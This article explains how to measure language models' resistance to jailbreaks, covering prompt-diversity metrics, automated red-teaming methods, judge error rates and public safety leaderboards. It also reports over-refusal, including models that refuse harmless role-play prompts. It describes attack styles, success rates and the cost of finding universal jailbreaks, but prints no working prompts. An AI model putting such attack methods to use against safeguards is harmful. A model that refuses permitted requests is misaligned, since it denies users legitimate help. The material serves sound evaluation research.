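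Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small datasets make experiments faster and cheaper, and that 50 requests can be enough to reveal a large effect. In another field of testing, 100 carefully chosen questions closely approximated models' scores on a knowledge test with more than 15,000. But this works only if the small set represents the large one. A tester with a limited budget may therefore learn more about overall safety from 30 requests in each of five forms than from 150 in one, even though each of the five estimates is rough.

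### When a narrow test is enough

One verified success disproves a claim that a model always refuses a certain request. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of attacks an "existence proof" and exclude it from their criticism because it doesn't depend on a rate. For this purpose, testers can reasonably concentrate on the attribute they think is most likely to work.

Testing one attribute is also appropriate when the question is only about that attribute. A developer who has trained a model to resist role-play can check the change with new role-play prompts, though other attributes need a separate test in case the training made the model worse elsewhere. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of length have to keep the other attributes fixed to avoid confounding. Their result estimates that effect under those conditions and doesn't measure the model's overall attack success rate.

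Sometimes the product rules out most attributes. If a customer-service form accepts only 200 characters, its developer doesn't need to test prompts many pages long. The form could still receive a short role-play or a request in another language, so the developer would have to test those.

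## Measuring and generating diversity in test prompts

Testers who need a broad test have to obtain varied prompts and check that they are varied. The number of prompts is a poor guide to their diversity, since more than 45% of AdvBench's requests are near-duplicates of another request. Researchers measure diversity numerically in several ways, but the results can differ sharply because some measures compare wording and others compare meaning or count categories.

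### The usual measures

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-grams in a set of prompts divided by the total number, so a set with no repeated n-grams scores 1.

Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a score for how closely a machine translation matches reference translations. The tester scores each prompt as if the other prompts were its references, then averages the results. A value near 1 means the prompts repeat each other. BLEU usually combines the overlap for runs of one to four words, but *PersonaTeaming* (2026) counts only single words and reports 1 − Self-BLEU as its diversity score.

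Testers can measure the diversity of a set of prompts by averaging the embedding distance (1 minus the cosine similarity of two prompts' embeddings) over all pairs. They can also count how many categories of a taxonomy contain at least one prompt.

The harmless instructions "Tell me in French", "Tell me in verse" and "Tell me in character" contain 12 words in total but only six different ones, so the distinct score for single words is 6/12, or 0.5. In each instruction, three of the four words also occur in another instruction, so Self-BLEU for single words is 0.75. The table compares these instructions with "Act as a pirate", "Play the wizard now" and "Imagine being my gardener".

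| Measure | French, verse, character | Pirate, wizard, gardener |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct single words | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Distinct word pairs | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Self-BLEU (single words) | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Attributes varied | 3 | 1 |

The wording of the pirate set is as diverse as possible, but all three sentences only assign a persona. The other set looks repetitive but covers language, writing style and role-play. A tester who chose between them by Self-BLEU would pick the pirate set, which is worse for testing attributes.

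Embedding distance is less affected by synonyms, but it also depends on a prompt's subject. Two role-plays about different crimes may be further apart than a role-play and a plain question about the same crime. *AutoPI* (2026), a tool that generates prompt injections, reduces this problem by replacing each injection's goal and names with placeholders before computing the distance. Prompt length also affects the distance. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports average distances of 0.24 to 0.26 between short prompts for the same request and 0.20 to 0.21 between long ones, so a set of long prompts can look less varied than it is.

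*AutoPI* also reports the Vendi score, which turns similarities into an effective number of different prompts:

VS = exp( −Σ λ_i ln λ_i ),

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between k prompts, divided by k. If all k prompts are identical, the score is 1. If no two have anything in common, it is k. Four prompts that form two identical pairs, with nothing in common between the pairs, score 2.

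The Vendi score and the number of categories filled both tend to grow with the number of prompts, so comparisons need sets of equal size. Category counts can also be circular. *AutoPI* generates its attacks from the PIAtlas taxonomy and measures coverage with the same taxonomy, so high coverage might only reflect how the tool produced its prompts. The embedding measures provide a check independent of the taxonomy.

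### COLD-Attack's diversity scores

In 2024, Guo and colleagues compared the diversity of COLD-Attack's prompts with that of two other methods, both named AutoDAN. Liu's version modifies handwritten jailbreaks, while Zhu's builds fluent text one token at a time. The success percentages again come from GPT-4's judgments on 50 requests.

| Method | Llama 2: success | Llama 2: Self-BLEU | Llama 2: distinct n-grams | Vicuna: Self-BLEU | Vicuna: distinct n-grams |
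|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD-Attack | 66 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| AutoDAN (Liu) | 66 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| AutoDAN (Zhu) | 68 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

The three methods succeeded almost equally often on Llama 2, but some produced much more repetitive prompts than others. A tester could not have learned this from the success rates.

COLD-Attack's prompts were the most varied by both measures, but the measures rank the other two methods differently on Vicuna. Zhu's Self-BLEU scores of 1.00 are puzzling. A Self-BLEU of 1 means every n-gram counted also occurs in another prompt. Each different n-gram then occurs at least twice, so the distinct score cannot exceed 0.5. But on Guanaco, Zhu's method has a Self-BLEU of 1.00 and a distinct score of 0.58, so the two measures must cover different n-gram lengths or different groups of prompts. Neither measure counts the tactics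 the prompts used.

### Mining tactics from real conversations

Testers can build a varied set of prompts by collecting tactics that people already use. For *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) searched two public collections of chatbot conversations whose users had not been told to attack anything. They kept a message from a flagged conversation if it also drew a harmful response from a lightly protected model. They identified 35 tactics by hand in about 200 of these prompts, then had GPT-4 look for known and new tactics in all 16,854. GPT-4 recorded 105,438 instances, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters of tactics with similar definitions.

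For comparison, they found 162 clusters in 400 prompts written by PAIR and 510 in 666 jailbreak templates from an earlier collection. That is about 41 clusters per 100 prompts for PAIR and 77 for the templates, compared with about 34 for the conversations. But the conversations supplied far more prompts, and new clusters become rarer as a collection grows, so these rates understate the conversations' relative variety. Determining which source is more varied would require samples of equal size.

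The WildTeaming program writes a test prompt by drawing several tactics at random and having a language model apply them to a seed request. Two filters then discard drafts that are off topic or no longer request something harmful.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how many different successes a method could find. They gave each method 30 attempts per request and calculated

(1/5) · (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅),

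where A_i is the share of requests for which the method finds i different successes. Two successful prompts count as different if their embedding similarity is below 0.75. The table gives results for 159 HarmBench requests. The AutoDAN here is Liu's version.

| Method | Vicuna: ordinary ASR | Vicuna: average for one to five successes | Vicuna: tactic clusters | GPT-4: ordinary ASR | GPT-4: average for one to five successes |
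|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming | 93.1 | 88.1 | 55 | 79.9 | 60.1 |
| PAIR | 94.3 | 59.5 | 27 | 78.6 | 44.9 |
| AutoDAN | 89.3 | 19.4 | 36 | not tested | not tested |

A method that found only one success for each request would average 20%, which is almost exactly AutoDAN's result. The ordinary ASR does not show this weakness.

Counting tactic clusters ranks the methods differently than average similarity does. AutoDAN's successful prompts were nearly identical, with an average similarity of 0.97, but they contained more tactic clusters than PAIR's, probably because each long prompt combines many tactics. WildTeaming and PAIR had the same average similarity, 0.53, but WildTeaming's successful prompts contained twice as many clusters.

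### Filling a grid of attributes

A tester can also start from a taxonomy and try to find a successful prompt for every combination of its categories. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) used a grid of ten hazard categories and ten attack styles, such as role-play and misspellings. They filled the grid using quality-diversity search, which looks for the best prompt in each cell instead of a single best prompt overall.

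At each step, the program takes a prompt from the grid and has a language model rewrite it for a different cell. A judge compares the responses to the new prompt and that cell's current prompt, and the program keeps the prompt that drew the more harmful response. The program chooses cells with weak prompts more often. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the 100 prompts succeeded on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% on Mistral and Vicuna.

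A full grid can still contain repetitive prompts, because the categories overlap and one effective prompt may fit many cells with small changes. Samvelyan and colleagues discard rewrites that are too similar to the prompt they came from, about 24% of the total. Without this filter, the ASR rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79, an increase in repetition that a count of filled cells would not have shown.

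The cell labels also need checking. The program chooses the cell before writing the prompt and does not classify the result, so a prompt in the "role play" column may contain no role play. People could label a sample of prompts without seeing the assigned cells to find out how often this happens.

Later methods keep the grid but change what goes into it. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) also defines diversity by hazard category and attack style, but searches for a varied set of attackers. *RainbowPlus* (2025) stores every sufficiently good prompt in a cell instead of only the best one, which makes it easier to see whether a model has one weakness in that cell or many.

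#### JailBound

*JailBound*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), added a third dimension, the domain in which a request is set, such as science or law enforcement. Its test has 26,554 prompts covering 169 combinations of hazard, domain and attack type. They trained a language model to write a prompt for any combination, so they can extend the test without collecting new examples.

They then refined the prompts with two searches. The first looks for areas where attacks succeed and small changes to the prompt make little difference, which would indicate a cluster of failures. The second looks for places where a small change could turn a refusal into compliance, or the reverse. To compare the results, they made small changes to the model's numerical representation of each prompt. At one typical size of change, the judge's verdict flipped 8.9% of the time for prompts from the first search and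 34.0% for those from the second. The searches therefore found different kinds of prompts, but a low flip rate alone does not establish a cluster of failures, because a model that steadily refuses would also have a low flip rate.

Wu and colleagues also report a risk coverage rate, the share of hazard categories with at least one successful attack. OpenChat had an average ASR of 67.6% and a coverage rate of 39.4%, while Zephyr had an ASR of 44.8% and a coverage rate of 83.5%. They conclude that Zephyr fails less often but across more hazard categories.

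This conclusion depends on how the prompts are distributed across categories. If every category had the same number of prompts, the share of categories with at least one successful prompt could not be lower than the share of prompts that succeed. For OpenChat, it is lower, so if both figures describe the same prompts, some categories must have many more prompts than others. A category with few prompts has fewer chances to include a successful one.

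### Selecting from a large pool

*Jailbreak Distillation* uses existing attack methods and focuses on selecting from the prompts they produce. The researchers ran four methods on four small "development models" to turn 200 HarmBench requests into a large pool of single-message prompts. They then selected 500 and tested them on ten other models.

They judge a benchmark by three criteria: effectiveness, separability and diversity. Effectiveness is the average ASR across the models tested. Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Diversity is measured by coverage and versatility. Coverage is the share of seed requests that the benchmark includes. Versatility, which is similar to union coverage, is the share of seed requests with at least one success, averaged across models.

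| Selection rule | Effectiveness | Separability | Versatility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1 | 86.7 | 66.7 | 95.0 |
| Most successful prompts | 81.8 | 71.1 | 66.9 | 77.5 |
| Best prompts for each request in turn | 73.3 | 84.4 | 85.4 | 100.0 |
| Best for each request, then most successful | 80.3 | 75.6 | 81.0 | 100.0 |

Choosing the most successful prompts left out more than a fifth of the requests. It also separated only 32 of the 45 pairs of models, while random selection separated 39. When most prompts succeed on most models, the models' scores are too close together to separate as many pairs. A developer looking for weaknesses might accept this, but a buyer comparing models would do better with the rule that takes the best prompts for each request in turn.

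None of these criteria measures the diversity of tactics, so a benchmark built on a single role-play could still have perfect coverage.

### Success and variety

Rewarding a search only for successful attacks gives it no incentive to move on from a tactic that works. Tava measured this effect by training one language model to attack another, rewarding it only for success while the defending model also learned. Against the original defender, the share of 26 requests for which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85% across three training runs. Attacks on the same request also became more similar, with the average embedding distance between them falling by 37% to 39%, or by 28% to 32% after a rough correction for length.

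The tactics changed as well. Hypothetical framing accounted for none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes but 63% of the successes late in training. Embedding distance did not capture how much runs differed in their reliance on a single tactic. At the end, the most common tactic accounted for 79% of successes in one run and 32% in another, although both had lost nearly the same amount of spread (36% and 38%). A program assigned the tactic labels, and the experiment used only one pair of small models, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere.

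Attacks can become more successful without becoming less varied. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics from WildTeaming's data. There are more than 8 trillion ways to combine a request with two tactics, so random combination tries only a tiny fraction. The paper's program uses a small neural network to predict which combinations will succeed, tries a promising one, and updates its predictions after each result. Its "subtle" setting explores more, while its "aggressive" setting favours what has already worked. The table shows the results of 10,000 attempts on Llama 3 70B, with one tactic per attempt.

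| Result | Random | Subtle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Different tactics among them | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
| Average similarity of attacks | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |

The subtle setting found more successes than random combination and covered more requests and tactics, with almost no increase in similarity. The aggressive setting found nearly three times as many successes as the subtle one but covered fewer requests, using each about four times on average. The trade-off between success and diversity therefore appeared only in the aggressive setting.

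Some of the apparent successes may be errors by the judge, a single guard model. A program that learns from a judge's verdicts can also learn which harmless responses the judge misclassifies as harmful.

Another approach is to penalise repetition during training. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) lowers the attacker's reward when a new prompt resembles earlier successes, measured by Self-BLEU and embedding similarity. *AutoPI* warns that surface edits can increase embedding distance, so the attacker might avoid some of the penalty by rewording the same tactic. A tester would still have to check separately whether the tactics differ.

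### Prompts kept because they beat particular models

Selecting prompts by their success on one model makes that model look worse than others. Samvelyan and colleagues tested each finished grid on models other than the one used to develop it. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which at least one of four responses was unsafe.

| Prompts developed on | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
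|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95 | 57 | 64 | 67 | 48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 90 | 82 | 75 | 66 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 10 | 96 | 65 | 12 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3 | 16 | 93 | 93 | 41 |

Each of the first four models did worst on the prompts developed against it. Llama 3 looks much safer than Llama 2 on prompts developed against Llama 2 but much less safe on prompts developed against Llama 3, so neither set compares the two fairly. Llama 2 would look almost invulnerable on prompts developed against Mistral, although the search found 95 successful prompts out of 100 when it targeted Llama 2 directly.

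The prompts that work best on one model may not transfer best to others. Wu and colleagues developed prompts on Qwen2.5-14B, where their search for stable successes did better than their search for sensitive cases. On other models, the order was reversed. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the sensitive cases succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the stable successes. On GPT-4.1, the rates were 35.6% and 23.4%.

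Using several development models reduces the bias. When *Jailbreak Distillation* removed the Llama or Gemma models from development and rebuilt the benchmark, the ASRs of other models in the same family changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. The paper also built a second benchmark that shared no prompts with the original, and only four of the 45 pairs of models changed order.

These checks are good evidence against strong favouritism between model families, but they don't rule out a bias shared by all the development models. A hardened version of Llama 3 had an ASR of only 7%. It may be very robust, or the selection may have missed its weaknesses because none of the development models had a similar defence. A tester could investigate by running a new search directly on the hardened model. They could also keep a random sample of the original pool to check whether models rank differently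 on selected and unselected prompts.

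## Running and scoring a test across attributes

A varied set of prompts is useful only if the tester can compare how a model responds to each kind. MLCommons uses a paired protocol, which tests each model on plain seed requests and again on jailbreak prompts made from them. The same judge scores both sets, so any change in the share of safe responses should come from turning the requests into jailbreaks.

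### The paired protocol in version 0.5

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) used this protocol in *AILuminate Security* for version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. They applied every attack to each of 1,200 seed requests from 12 hazard categories, so that no attack had an easier set than another. The judge saw each response next to the original seed request. They can calculate the resilience gap, here the drop in the share of safe responses, for each hazard and each attack.

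A benchmark run in October 2025 tested 39 unnamed open-weight models. Each attack was a single message that either put the request in a template, such as a fictional scene, or encoded it, for example by translating it into a rare language. This release of the benchmark left out attacks tuned by a search program. Under attack, the average share of safe responses fell from 79.89% to 60.07%. Every model did worse, and 35 of the 39 dropped at least one grade on the benchmark's five-grade scale.

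The choice of attack mattered more than the hazard. For 11 of the 12 hazards, the drop in the share of safe responses was within six percentage points of the average. But compared with plain requests, all but one of the attacks lowered this share by more than 30 points on at least one model, and all but one raised it on at least one model. In a smaller test with images and five models, one attack always worked on one model and never worked on another. Goel and colleagues conclude that the results depend critically on which attacks the benchmark includes. They add that weak attacks dilute the average because each attack has the same weight.

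The resilience gap can mislead when a model does badly on the plain requests, because its safe-response rate has less room to fall. Sexual content had the smallest gap, 6.4 points, but also the lowest starting rate of safe responses, 59.3%. Hate had a gap of 25.7 points from a starting rate of 88.9%. Relative to those starting rates, safe responses fell by 11% for sexual content and 29% for hate, so the low starting rate explains only part of the difference. A model that complied with every plain request would have a gap of zero, so the tester should report both rates as well as the gap.

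The gap is also a net figure. If a model gives 80 safe responses out of 100 before the attack and 60 after it, 20 responses may have changed from safe to unsafe, or 35 may have changed that way and 15 from unsafe to safe. Goel and colleagues propose reporting the changes in both directions. Many changes from unsafe to safe would suggest the attack confuses the model on some requests, as a cipher might.

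In February 2026, Maple and colleagues published the method for the next version of the MLCommons benchmark without comparative scores for models. They criticize existing benchmarks for lacking a principled way to choose attacks, which makes the selection look arbitrary and prevents anyone from confidently comparing systems or interpreting an improvement. This may be why they left out scores. Version 0.5 had shown how strongly the selection affects the result, so a new ranking would have had little value until MLCommons had settled how to make it. Their method adds several variants of each mechanism and divides attacks into tiers. Only the first tier counts toward the benchmark's results, while the others give researchers broader coverage.

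### Judge errors by attribute

A judge's error rate can vary across attributes, because the form of a prompt affects the form of the answer. Enciphered answers need decoding before the judge scores them. When the answer is a story, a judge may flag it because its characters talk about a crime, or may overlook real instructions that appear as dialogue.

Some answers begin with a warning and then give the harmful help. A search for refusal phrases will count these as refusals. The opposite error is to count an answer as harmful when it agrees enthusiastically but supplies nothing usable. This is a particular risk when the prompt dictates the answer's opening words, since a judge may give too much weight to a cooperative opening.

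The effect of these errors is easy to calculate. If t is the true share of unsafe responses, m the share of unsafe responses that the judge misses, and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags, the measured share is

measured = f + (1 − m − f) · t.

Suppose plain requests and fictional scenes both produce unsafe responses 10% of the time, and the judge misses 20% of the unsafe responses to each. If it wrongly flags 5% of the safe responses to plain requests but 30% of those to fictional scenes, the measured rates will be 12.5% and 35%. Fictional scenes will appear almost three times as effective as plain requests, although the two are equally effective.

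This could be a serious problem for version 0.5. Goel and colleagues applied all the attacks to a set of 921 labeled items and tested five candidate judges on it. The judge they chose missed 17.1% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. The alternatives were worse overall. One missed 84.8% and wrongly flagged only 1.3%, while another missed 11.4% but wrongly flagged 75.9%.

With the chosen judge's error rates, the measured unsafe rate of 39.9% under attack would correspond to a true rate of about 19%. The measured rate on plain requests was only 20.1%, below the judge's false alarm rate of 29.7% on the labeled set, so the judge must have raised false alarms less often on those requests. If it made no errors there, judge errors under attack could account for the whole resilience gap. That assumption is extreme, and the labeled set may have been harder to judge than the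 benchmark. Judge errors also distort high rates less, since a measured rate of 60% would correspond to a true rate of 57%. Even so, the average gap of 19.8 points is much less certain than a figure reported to one decimal place suggests.

A stricter judge can make the opposite error and miss successful attacks. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI had a language model score each response for compliance, for relevance to the request, and for how many items it contained from a list of harmful details. A response counted as a successful attack only if it reached a threshold on all three scores, which guards against counting compliant but useless responses. On 600 responses that people had labeled, this judge wrongly flagged only 2.3% of failed attacks but missed 23.6% of successful ones. The true error rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers rechecked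 only the cases in which the judge and the people disagreed, so they would not have caught cases in which both were wrong.

The judge's missed successes affect the leaderboard's main result. At the average error rate, a jailbreak that worked every time would have a measured success rate of about 76%, barely above the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. In biology, where the judge missed 33% of successes, the measured rate would be 67%, and the jailbreak would not count as universal. The judge evidently doesn't miss that many for every jailbreak, since the researchers found ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. But finding none on its successor, Grok 4.5, is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems.

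Maple and colleagues recommend an "attack-aware" assessment of reliability, to separate a model's robustness from variation in the judge. In practice, the tester needs people to label a sample of responses for each attribute, and can then use the formula to correct each rate. Small samples make the correction imprecise. For example, if the judge wrongly flags 5 of 50 safe responses, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 4% and 21%.

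### Harmless prompts with the same attributes

A model that refused every role-play would score perfectly on role-play jailbreaks but would be useless to a novelist or language teacher who needed role-play. To detect this over-refusal, the tester needs harmless prompts with the same attributes as the harmful ones. In the code-word example, the tester could keep the scene and the gatekeeper but ask for the building's opening hours. If the model refuses that too, it is probably reacting to the role-play and not to the request for a secret. GPT-4o's reluctance to release information for a correct password inside a jailbreak template, described earlier, is an example of over-refusal.

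The tester can use the same harmless prompts to check the model's understanding, as described earlier for ciphers, provided that wrong answers are counted separately from refusals.

The harmless requests should not be too easy. Almost any model will share a soup recipe but may refuse to explain how to store pesticides safely. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that uses harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm, which makes the harmless ones a harder test. Matching the subject doesn't show whether a model refuses role-play prompts regardless of their content, though, unless the harmless requests also use role-play.

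Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines the two results into a weighted average that gives more weight to refusing harmful requests. A combined score prevents a model from winning by refusing everything, but it can hide important differences. If refusing harmful requests counts for 70% of the score and answering harmless ones for 30%, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 65% of harmless ones scores 86, the same as a model that refuses 80% and answers 100%. A bank and a poison-control centre might reasonably choose different models despite the equal scores. Scale AI, which also tests models, avoids this problem on its FORTRESS leaderboard by publishing a risk score and an over-refusal score side by side.

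### Three current public tests

Three organisations published or updated large comparisons of models in the second half of 2026. Their results are hard to compare because each organisation measures success differently.

| | Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Gray Swan's tracker | FAR.AI's leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest figures | December 2026 | November 2026 | July 2026 |
| Hazards in the jailbreak tests | Cyberattacks, self-harm, child safety and mass-casualty weapons | Chemical and biological weapons | Mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks |
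| Prompts | Four public tests and one with common jailbreak techniques | Private attacks of one or several messages | 1,500 fixed combinations of 67 techniques |
| Main figure | Weighted average of refusals and harmless answers | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak |

The Safety Index launched on December 1 with 56 models. It deliberately covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out subjects such as bias, where the right answer is a matter of judgment. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services but runs open-weight models without any safety filters, to imitate a motivated attacker. A difference between an open and a closed model may therefore come from the filters rather than the training.

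Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has jailbreak results for 54 models. Among the newest, jailbreaks succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra in 1.4% of attempts on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons. The rates were 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are for single attempts, and the chance of at least one success rises with repeated attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 50 attempts on chemical weapons would have a 51% chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 95% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts vary in quality and requests vary in difficulty, so these estimates are only a rough guide.

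*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search with FAR.AI's software. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyberattacks alone, and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. These costs are from July and don't apply to the newer models that OpenAI and Google have since released.

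Someone who wants to know whether a safeguard will deter an amateur can interpret a cost more easily than a success rate, but the cost depends on the attacker's method. FAR.AI also had an experienced tester design 500 combinations by hand. On Grok 4.5, 385 of those (77%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 63 of 1,000 random combinations (6%). On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% of the hand-designed combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 2% of the random ones. An attacker with that tester's experience would have paid far less than the published cost.

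None of the three main figures is broken down by attribute, so a buyer can't tell from them whether a model is vulnerable to role-play, translation or something else. Only the Safety Index lowers a model's score for refusing harmless requests.

### Whether fixed tests matter against a determined attacker

A model can do well on every item in a fixed test and still be jailbroken within an hour by a determined attacker who changes each prompt that fails. One could therefore argue that testing attribute by attribute is irrelevant.

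Good evidence supports this objection. In GAO's covert tests, the prepared prompts reportedly failed on all four chatbots, and the investigators succeeded only when they improvised. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compared single prompts with attacks that continue over several messages, on 15 models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look equally safe against single prompts, which succeeded 2.19% and 2.74% of the time, but the longer attacks succeeded 11.16% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 24.68% on GPT-5.4. For 8 of the 15 models, the success rates for single prompts and longer attacks differed by more than 15 percentage points.

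FAR.AI concedes part of this objection. Its researchers left out methods that revise a prompt in response to the model's answers because running them for every combination would cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The objection is therefore strongest for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models on which they found nothing.

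But adaptive testing sometimes reveals less risk than fixed testing. Cisco found that the longer attacks did worse than single prompts on all three of Amazon's Nova models, so testing with only the longer attacks would have underestimated the risk. Adaptive results also depend heavily on who does the testing. In one set of figures from Gray Swan's public contests, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and only 1,179 people (26%) ever succeeded. If the more skilled participants spend more time on one model than on another, the comparison will be unfair even when the models are anonymous.

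With a fixed test, every model receives the same prompts, so differences in the testers' skill can't affect the comparison. FAR.AI's results suggest that such a test can identify the right weak points even when it underestimates how weak they are. The random and expert prompts produced nearly the same ranking of ten combinations of model and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This support is only partial because the ten combinations come from just two models and the expert didn't revise prompts in response to the models' answers.

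Fixed tests are also better for diagnosis. FAR.AI's program combined techniques at random, which limits confounding. The researchers could therefore estimate a technique's effect by comparing success rates with and without it. Some techniques raised success on both susceptible models and in every domain, while others helped only in some cases. An adaptive attacker keeps whatever seems to work, which makes confounding more likely.

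A developer can also rerun a fixed test on each new version of a model. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked on the new model without changes. Rerunning a list of known jailbreaks before release would have taken little effort and revealed this.

Only adaptive testing can show whether a model has weaknesses nobody has listed, and how quickly an attacker's chances improve with effort. It can also expose a defence that only recognises a fixed test's prompts. The objection is therefore right that a low attack success rate on a fixed test is weak evidence that a model will withstand a determined attacker, but a high rate is strong evidence that it won't, since the attacker could use the same prompts.

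Attacks collected with one approach can be used in the other. Gray Swan runs public contests to collect adaptive attacks and uses some of them in its private tests. It relaunched its contest platform in October with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Tests built this way have the bias described earlier for prompts that researchers select because they beat particular models, so a model that was attacked in a contest may look worse than one that wasn't.

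### Published prompts in training data

Developers patch published jailbreaks deliberately, as described earlier, and may also collect them by accident when they scrape the web. Either way, a fixed test loses value as its prompts become known.

Testers differ in whether they use public or private prompts. MLCommons took the seed requests for version 0.5 from a public practice set, but keeps a separate hidden set for its main safety benchmark. Gray Swan keeps all its test items private so that they stay out of training data. The FAR.AI researchers start from public jailbreaks but rewrite them, because they expect companies to have patched their models against the exact wording.

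Outsiders can't check private prompts for faults. Golchin and Wetter could find the near-duplicates in AdvBench only because it was public. Private prompts may not stay private either, since testing a closed model means sending them to its developer's servers. An organisation can reduce both problems by publishing a sample of its prompts and replacing the hidden ones regularly.

Comparing published and new prompts, as suggested earlier for role-play, can also reveal contamination, but it needs a control. Suppose a model refuses 98% of the published prompts and 80% of the new ones. The new prompts might be more effective, so the tester also needs to run both sets on an older model whose training ended before the published set came out. If that model refuses 70% of the published prompts and 68% of the new ones, the new set is only slightly more effective, and contamination probably explains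 most of the first model's 18-point difference. This assumes that the new prompts aren't especially effective against newer models.

### A worked report

This invented example shows how a tester could report results for one model. The tester writes 200 seed requests in six forms and collects one response to each prompt. The tester also writes 100 harmless requests in the same six forms. All figures are percentages, and the 95% intervals use the Wilson method, which works better than the simple formula when rates are close to zero.

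| Form of the prompt | Attack success rate | 95% interval | Harmless prompts: refused | Harmless prompts: misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 2 | 0.8–5.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Role-play | 18 | 13.3–23.9 | 34 | 1 |
| Persuasive appeal | 29 | 23.2–35.6 | 2 | 0 |
| Tamil translation | 11 | 7.4–16.1 | 6 | 9 |
| Cipher | 3 | 1.4–6.4 | 5 | 71 |
| Long document | 7 | 4.2–11.4 | 3 | 12 |

The model misunderstood 71% of the harmless questions in cipher, which may partly explain why its cipher result looks almost as good as its result for plain requests. If it also understood only 29% of the harmful questions in cipher, it complied with about 10% of the ones it understood.

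The role-play result is also less reassuring than it looks, because the model refused a third of the harmless role-plays. Some of its resistance to the harmful ones therefore probably comes from refusing role-play in general. If the developer corrects that, the attack success rate for role-play may rise, so the tester should run both sets again. By contrast, the model answered nearly all the harmless persuasive appeals and complied with 29% of the harmful ones, which suggests that it interprets these prompts correctly but doesn't reliably refuse the harmful ones.

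A second table gives the overall results and the limits of the test.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Average attack success rate, with equal weights | 11.7% |
| Worst attribute | Persuasive appeal: 29% |
| Worst attribute, repeated with 200 new seed requests | 26% (interval 20.4–32.5%) |
| Union coverage of the six forms | 46% (interval 39.2–52.9%) |
| Judge errors | People checked 50 responses for each form; rates not corrected |
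| Model settings | Developer's standard settings, with input and output filters on |
| Not tested | Conversations of several messages, adaptive attacks, images, combinations of attributes, languages other than English and Tamil |

The tester retests the worst attribute with new requests because the highest of six measured rates is likely to be partly luck. An attacker who tried all six forms would succeed on nearly half of the requests. This union coverage is almost four times the average rate for a single form, partly because the attacker gets more attempts.

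Readers can also recalculate the average for their own use. If a product accepts only short English messages and nobody uses ciphers in it, the relevant forms are the plain request, role-play and persuasion, and the average rises from 11.7% to 16.3%. For a product that holds long conversations, the last entry in the second table matters most, because the tester has no results for that use.
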